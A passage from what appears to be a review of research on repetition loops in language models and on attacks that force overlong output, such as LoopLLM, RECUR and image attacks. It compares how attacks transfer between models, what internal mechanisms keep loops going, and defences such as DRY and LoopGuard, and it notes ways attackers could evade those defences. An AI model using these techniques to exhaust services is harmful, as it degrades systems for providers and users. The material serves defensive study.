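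These results are less dramatic than they sound, because the researchers capped replies at 4,096 tokens. GPT-5 averaged almost half that many on ordinary questions in the BenchOverflow tests, without any attack. A budget of 10,000 tokens allows only two replies at the cap, so the search must have succeeded very quickly. Some of these models may write long replies to almost any strange input.

The replies were also longer at higher temperatures, in tests from 0 to 1.7. The attack by Dong and colleagues, which used the models' internals, had worked less well as the temperature rose. Both results follow because a higher temperature brings the probabilities of tokens closer together. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the rest. A temperature of 2 lowers the end token's probability to 0.75, so the model is more likely to continue. If an attack has pushed the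 end token down to 0.1, the same temperature raises it to 0.25, so the model is more likely to stop.

Li and colleagues tried to block the attack with a detector that cut off replies containing too many repeated four-token sequences. It gave little protection, which they attributed to replies that repeated the same ideas in varied wording. This suggests padding more than a strict repetition loop, but they did not measure how common either was.

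Long reasoning can also make an answer worse indirectly, by using up the output cap before the model answers. This sometimes happened in the LongWeave tests, which had no attacker. An attack that only adds reasoning could therefore stop the model from giving a correct answer, even if its reasoning is sound.

### From one model to another

An attacker can search for prompts directly on a commercial model, or prepare an attack on an open model and reuse it elsewhere. Li and colleagues tried both. For the second approach, they used prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

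The prompts worked poorly on four other models from the Llama family, which replied with fewer than 800 tokens. They also mostly failed on four unrelated models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Devstral Medium. But they often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek reasoning data, including three Qwen models of different sizes. Many of those replies ran past 4,096 tokens.

Li and colleagues concluded that the weakness probably comes from this later stage of training, not from the Llama design. Their comparison is good evidence for this, and it fits the finding that reasoning versions of a model loop more than its chat versions. However, it doesn't separate the weakness from a general tendency to write longer replies. The other Llama models were not trained to write long chains of reasoning, so they would tend to give shorter replies to any prompt.

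For the other tasks, there is less evidence about commercial models. Fu and colleagues also tested LingoLoop's images on other models, including commercial ones, and concluded that they transfer better than earlier attacks, but this doesn't mean that a commercial model wrote until it reached its cap. Chen and colleagues added one letter to slow a translation model on Hugging Face's commercial service from 0.9 seconds to 20.4, but the model itself was open. Gao and colleagues attacked only versions of Whisper that anyone can download.

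None of these attacks was tested on a model released in 2026. Li and colleagues queried the commercial models in June and July 2025 and notified the providers that October, so the providers may have changed their defences since.

| Task | Longer output shown | Worse output shown | Tested on models of 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, up to 28 times with one change | Not measured | No |
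| Sentence completion and code | Yes, judging by response time | Not measured; the reported measures are time and energy | No |
| Image description | Yes, about 7 to 15 times | Partly: more repetition, but no score for accuracy | Yes, small open models |
| Speech recognition | Yes, about 10 to 14 times | Yes, but doubling the transcript added length with few extra mistakes | No |
| Reasoning | Yes, up to a cap of 4,096 tokens | Not measured | Yes, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |

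## Whether induced loops and spontaneous loops have the same cause

Several of the attacks on image and speech models ended in repeated text, and models also fall into repetition loops without being attacked. If the model is in the same state in both cases, the attacks have exposed a weakness that any user could run into. Otherwise, we may learn little from the attacks beyond how they work.

A loop may start for one reason and continue for another. A hostile prompt and a hard arithmetic problem could push a model into repetition in different ways, and the same process could then keep it repeating.

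### Why a loop can be impossible to leave

Chen and Wang set aside how loops start and calculated how likely they are to continue. While a model stays in a loop, its text so far is known exactly, so each token of the next copy has a fixed probability. The chance of another full copy is the product of those probabilities. If Qⱼ is that product for the j-th further copy, then

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

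Suppose the repeated span has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. With sampling from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1, the chance of another copy is 36% and the chance of ten more copies is about 1 in 28,500, so this loop would end quickly.

With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the most likely token reaches the threshold alone, so the program discards every alternative and the token's probability rises from 0.95 to 1. The same happens at all 20 positions, so the loop can't end before the output cap. Chen and Wang call this a lock. A single position where the top token's probability is below 0.9 prevents it. If that probability is 0.85 and the main rival has 0.10, top-p keeps both tokens, and the model has about a 10.5% chance of leaving the loop on each pass.

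Greedy decoding locks a loop as soon as the repeated token is the most probable one at every position, even if its lead is narrow. Low temperatures also make a loop easier to lock. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p at 0.9, a token needs a probability of only about 0.82 to be certain to be chosen.

Chen and Wang measured this on their eleven models, using 150 spans of text for each. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the spans, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten copies measured, while none did without top-p. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked after 5 to 71 copies.

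However, top-p is not the main reason that loops last. Chen and Wang also had models write freely at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p switched off, so that no loop could lock. Qwen3-4B still looped up to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 structured answers, compared with 59 at its recommended settings. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 40, compared with 54. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

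The model's probabilities alone can therefore keep it in a loop, even without top-p. After 200 copies, Qwen3-8B typically had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of leaving the loop on each copy. A 3,000-token limit fits 150 copies of a 20-token span, so at that rate the model would leave the loop only about 2% of the time.

The survival formula doesn't depend on what started the loop, so an attacker's loop and a spontaneous one with the same token probabilities last equally long on average under the same settings. Experiments are needed to show whether the probabilities are the same.

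### Attention to the repeated text

The LoopGuard study by Xu and colleagues offers an explanation of why the probabilities stay so high. In many models, how strongly one token attends to another depends on the distance between them and not on where they are in the text. If a text repeats every 20 tokens, the model has nearly the same words at the same distances each time it reaches the same point in the cycle, so it weighs them in nearly the same way and makes nearly the same prediction.

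The key-value cache, which stores internal results for earlier tokens to save time, reinforces this because it fills with near-copies during a loop. Some systems save space by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones. On one of the study's tests, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 99.8% of runs with such a system and in 93.5% with a full cache.

*Circular Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in reasoning models. Their attention concentrates on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. This is normal and usually harmless, but once the recent tokens are all repetition, the model attends mostly to its own loop. Its entropy then falls toward zero, and its internal representation of a word becomes almost identical from one cycle to the next.

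These two studies examined loops caused by difficult requests written in plain language, not by optimised attacks. Their account of how a loop continues therefore applies to fairly ordinary loops, although the researchers chose the requests because they provoke repetition.

The attention account is also compatible with an effect of model size. Small models collapsed earlier in the LoopGuard tests, and Chen and Wang found a similar gap on one set of prompts, where a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of answers and a 4-billion-parameter one in 15.6%. Larger models may have more sources of information competing with the repeated text, or they may get stuck on the task less often.

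### How ordinary loops start

*Circular Reasoning* separates loops of digits from loops of statements, and the two seem to start differently. The researchers chose seven kinds of problem, including long division, square roots to up to 500 digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and had GPT-5 generate 100 of each. The table shows how often some of the models looped.

| Model | Type | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
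|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Text continuation | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 25% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial, with reasoning | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Commercial, with reasoning | 4% | 0.3% |

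Loops of digits affected every type of model. The correct answers to some of the calculations contain long runs of the same digits, such as zeros after a decimal point. Once such a run fills the recent text, the model continues the pattern.

Loops of statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. They tended to begin when the model could not solve the problem but, instead of stopping, started over with words such as "But" or "Wait". The ideas began to repeat before the wording did. When the researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal representation of them, the same groups kept recurring while the sentences still differed.

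A detector based on this early circling flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically well over 1,000 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers, so signs of an impasse aren't always followed by a loop. The finding fits the work of Pipis and colleagues, who traced loops to steps that a model had not learned to make.

These problems are unusual. On questions from a mathematics contest and a graduate-level science test, the commercial models almost never looped. Loops in everyday use probably come more often from requests for structured text, such as JSON (a data format), tables and logs. Chen and Wang tested two models on both structured text and prose, and both looped more in structured text. Three other models looped in 1%, 25% and 34% of their structured answers.

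A plausible reason is that each record in a structured document repeats the field names and punctuation of the one before. The recent text already contains several partial copies of a record, and the model falls into a loop if it repeats the values too.

### Loops that an attacker starts

Most attacks that lengthen answers work on the end token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoopLLM*, went after repetition instead. Their attack adds a suffix of 30 tokens to an ordinary question. The suffix starts as a short string of symbols repeated several times, and the program then replaces tokens one at a time, using the model's internals to choose replacements that lower this quantity:

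L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ pᵢ(tⱼ)

Here N is the length of the answer, and pᵢ(tⱼ) is the probability that the string's j-th symbol appears at position i of the answer. Lowering L makes the model more likely to write any of these symbols anywhere in its answer. The formula doesn't include the end token.

An experiment explains why the attack targets the model's answer. When the researchers put a repeated phrase into the user's message, it had little effect on most chat models, and the entropy of their answers stayed about the same. When they put the phrase into the model's own earlier output, a few copies brought the entropy close to zero. Chat models seem to start looping once their own output contains repeated text.

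The attack worked on most of the twelve open models that Li and colleagues tested with 100 ordinary questions. For five of these models, the table compares it with LLMEffiChecker, an earlier attack that delays the end token.

| Model | Output cap | Normal mean length | LLMEffiChecker: mean length, prompts reaching the cap | LoopLLM: mean length, prompts reaching the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 1,497, 19% | 7,439, 91% |
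| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 1,486, 23% | 3,892, 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,048 | 248 | 845, 19% | 1,700, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,024 | 284 | 679, 31% | 922, 80% |
| StableLM 3B | 1,024 | 222 | 619, 28% | 712, 46% |

The study's abstract and the survey by Gu and colleagues both state that LoopLLM reached over 90% of the maximum length and its rivals only 20%. In the detailed results, 20% is roughly the share of LLMEffiChecker's prompts that reached the maximum. LLMEffiChecker's mean output length was between 18% and 69% of the maximum on the twelve models, and LoopLLM's was between 70% and 100%. LoopLLM was much stronger, but the difference in length is smaller than the 90% and 20% figures suggest.

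The share of successful prompts is also a lenient measure. Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if more than an eighth of the runs, meaning at least three, reached the cap. On the most vulnerable models, though, the high mean lengths show that nearly all of the runs were long.

The answers LoopLLM induced resembled ordinary loops in two ways. Their entropy averaged 0.08 or 0.15, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 0.28 for normal answers. And once the repeated symbols became the most probable tokens, their probability rose with almost every repetition until it levelled off. *Learning to Break the Loop* and Chen and Wang both report the same kind of rise for sentences repeated by hand.

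Attacks on the end token gave different results. LLMEffiChecker's answers had an average entropy of 0.26, and those from the attack by Dong and colleagues had 0.29, about the same as normal text. An attack can therefore make a model write far too much without putting it into the state seen in loops. DGSlow also targeted the end token, so the longer replies it got from the 2023 chatbots may have had little to do with the loops that appear in ordinary use.

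Spontaneous loops are most common under greedy decoding, but GLM4-9B's answers under the LoopLLM attack were longest at a moderate temperature. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, they averaged 818 tokens under greedy decoding, 913 at a temperature of 0.6 and 698 at 1.2. The researchers suggest that the suffix makes the repeated symbols more probable but not always the most probable choice, so greedy decoding can keep picking something else. Random sampling will eventually pick one of the symbols, and the loop can begin. This difference is in how the loop starts, and it doesn't suggest that anything special keeps an induced loop going.

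Prompts made using small Llama models also drew long replies from commercial models. With replies capped at 2,048 tokens, 43% of these prompts made DeepSeek-V3 reach the cap and 37% made Gemini 2.5 Flash reach it, while none of the unaltered questions did. Li and colleagues attribute this to a tendency toward repetition that models share. In these tests, though, they measured only reply length and the share of prompts that reached the cap, so some replies may have been long without looping.

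An attacker can also imitate the impasses that start loops in reasoning models. *RECUR* (2026) takes a question with one correct answer and turns it into a false claim about the answer. The model then alternates between its own result and the claim, and the attack steers this alternation into a loop. If the account of impasses in *Circular Reasoning* is right, this attack and an unsolvable puzzle start loops in much the same way.

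### The same loop from two different prompts

*Repetitions are not all alike* makes the closest comparison of spontaneous and induced repetition. The researchers gave Pythia models, a family of small open models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts and let them continue with greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter model began repeating itself 82% of the time. For each of these loops, the researchers built a second prompt that showed the repeated text twice, and the model kept repeating it every time. This gave them a spontaneous loop and an induced loop with identical output.

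They then examined attention heads, the components that carry out a model's attention, and estimated how much each one contributed to continuing the loop. Two heads contributed in both induced and spontaneous loops. In spontaneous loops, many other heads also contributed a little. In induced loops, most heads contributed almost nothing, and a few made repetition less likely.

The two shared heads reached full strength later in the spontaneous loops, at about the time the model had written two copies of the span. The induced prompt already contains two copies. The researchers suggest that a spontaneous loop, once it reaches that point, triggers the same copying behaviour that the induced prompt triggers from the start. By the later cycles, the model was about equally confident in both conditions.

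Induced and spontaneous loops also differed under top-p sampling. When the prompt already contained several copies of the text, induced loops mostly kept repeating it, even at high thresholds. In spontaneous loops, the model often kept repeating but switched to different text. Spontaneous loops may therefore reflect a more general tendency to repeat, in which the model can enter one loop as easily as another.

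The evidence favours the view that induced and spontaneous loops partly share causes, but it comes from models that have at most 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained as chat assistants. The differences were also weaker in the smallest model. Showing a model a phrase twice is a mild way to induce repetition, and an optimised suffix may work differently.

### What different attacks have in common

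Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared loops from several attacks. Some came from altered images and others from optimised suffixes, including LoopLLM's. In another condition, they put a few repeated tokens at the start of the model's answer.

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to an internal representation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these additions changed from one cycle of a loop to the next, and looked for the layers where they were small and steady. The method identified the first four layers in loops from every attack, and layers 9 to 18 in normal answers. When the model was asked to repeat a word ten times and did so correctly, the results resembled those for normal answers, so repeated words alone don't explain the signal in the first four layers.

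The researchers then took answers that were looping because of an optimised suffix and replaced a small set of early values with those from the same request without the suffix. The share of looping answers fell from 100% to 20%, compared with 60% when they replaced an equal number of values at random. Putting the attack's values into a normal answer did not create a loop, although it cut the answer off after two tokens. The early values help to sustain these loops but are not enough to cause one.

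This is good evidence that different attacks reach a similar state, but it covers a narrow range of loops. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that made the model repeat one or two tokens at least ten times under greedy decoding, while the spontaneous loops of the larger Pythia models had an average cycle of about 25 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also included no spontaneous loops, so their study can't show whether those involve the same layers.

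### What remedies reveal about ordinary loops

If removing one cause ends the loops, that cause was probably keeping them going. Chen and Wang began with DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a decoding rule popular with people who run models on their own machines. DRY lowers a token's logit when the token would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and it multiplies the penalty by 1.75 for each additional matching token.

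To protect formatting, DRY doesn't let a match run across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. In structured text these characters come every few tokens, which limits the penalty. If the longest stretch of a loop without one of them is g tokens, and g is at least 3, the penalty can't exceed

0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³

With g at 6, the limit is about 4.3, which divides the odds of the repeated token by about 73. A token with a probability of 99.99% would still have about 99.3%, and top-p at 0.9 would make it certain again. With g at 8, the limit is about 13.1, the odds fall by a factor of about 500,000, and the same token drops to about 2%. (Both figures assume that DRY doesn't penalise the alternatives.)

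The tests closely matched this. Of the spans that locked under top-p, 61% stayed locked under DRY when g was 6 and 0.2% when g was 8. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that appeared despite DRY had a g of 7 or less.

Chen and Wang's remedy is to penalize a token based on how often it has already followed the same 24 tokens. The penalty triples with each recurrence after the second. Formatting characters don't interrupt the count. The table shows the results for 1,800 structured answers from five models.

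| Decoding rule | Answers with a loop | Answers looping to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

The penalty ended loops without changing the model, so a loop doesn't have to be permanent even in a model prone to looping. But the models still started loops, and they still left out many of the requested items after the loops ended. With both penalties, Qwen3-4B produced 38% of the requested items, up from 34% without them, and Llama-3.1-8B produced 73%, up from 66%. Qwen3-4B, at least, seems to have looped partly because it couldn't finish the task anyway.

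DRY alone sometimes replaced one loop with another. In one set of tests, the number of loops with a g of 5 or less rose from 70 to 83 with DRY on. Similarly, the Pythia models kept repeating under top-p, but the text they repeated changed.

The remedies also interfere with legitimate repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a derivation has to reuse expressions. With the count penalty alone, accuracy returned to about its normal level. When users asked for exact copies of a text, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10% with DRY, with or without the count penalty. Some answers contained extra spaces in the later copies, which got around the penalty.

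LoopGuard instead edits the model's memory. It checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high redundancy and constant high confidence. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated ending from the key-value cache and keeps the start of the request, a small sample of the older text and a few recent tokens. On prompts that made Qwen3-1.7B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model loop in 93.5% to 100% of runs, it reduced the rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%. With LoopGuard, answers averaged about 1,300 to 1,450 tokens, well below the 2,500-token limit.

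This is direct evidence that the repeated text keeps the loop going, since removing it let the model continue. Most answers needed three to five interventions, though, because the model tended to return to repetition after LoopGuard cleared the repeated text. The request or the task was probably leading it back. Xu and colleagues didn't grade the answers to these prompts, but on a separate test of questions that require several facts, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and the full cache 50.5.

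### Remedies against induced loops

Zhang and colleagues tried other remedies on loops caused by attacks. One prevented the model from repeating any phrase of a set length. Another weakened part of the internal representation at the early layer they had identified in their analysis. They tuned this second remedy only on altered images, then used it unchanged against text attacks. The table shows the share of answers that looped.

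| Model | Attack | No remedy | Repeated phrases forbidden | Early layer weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Altered image | 92% | 4% | 16% |
| | Optimised suffix | 96% | 4% | 56% |
| | LoopLLM | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Altered image | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Optimised suffix | 100% | 4% | 60% |
| | LoopLLM | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| LLaVA-7B | Altered image | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| | Optimised suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |

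The early-layer remedy worked better against the images it was tuned on than against most of the text attacks. If every attack had led to the same state, the remedy should have worked better against those text attacks. A partly shared state fits the results better and would also fit the Pythia experiment.

Forbidding repeated phrases ended nearly all of the loops, and the answers shrank to between 7 and 40 tokens on average. This rule is too strict for long documents, and Zhang and colleagues checked its side effects on questions with short answers, which seldom need a repeated phrase. Chen and Wang found that DRY without its protected characters also removed every loop, but the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were valid JSON fell from 31% to 18%. A ban on exact repetition doesn't stop every attack either. The image attack by Fu and colleagues still drove a model to its length cap when the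 model couldn't repeat any pair of tokens.

No one has tested the two remedies for ordinary loops on attacks. Chen and Wang used everyday requests and sentences that they had repeated themselves, Xu and colleagues used their own difficult prompts, and Zhang and colleagues tried neither remedy. The closest test is of a simple rule by Li and colleagues that stops an answer when one token repeats too many times in a row. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rule cut the success rate of LoopLLM's single-symbol version from 93% to 14%, but that of the version that repeats a five-token phrase only from 79% to 76%.

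Under Chen and Wang's formulas, the model should escape a loop of that phrase. The phrase contains one of the characters that DRY protects, so its longest unprotected stretch is four tokens and DRY's penalty can't exceed 1.4. Top-p at 0.9 would lock the loop again once each token's probability reached about 97.3%. But the count penalty would reach about 65 by the eleventh copy, 55 tokens into the loop, and the largest penalty needed to break any loop in their measurements was about 38.

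That calculation assumes that the attacked model favors its loop no more strongly than the models Chen and Wang measured, and that it repeats the phrase exactly. An attacker who knew about the penalty could aim for loops that change a word each time. Some of the models got past the penalty in a similar way, by inserting extra spaces.
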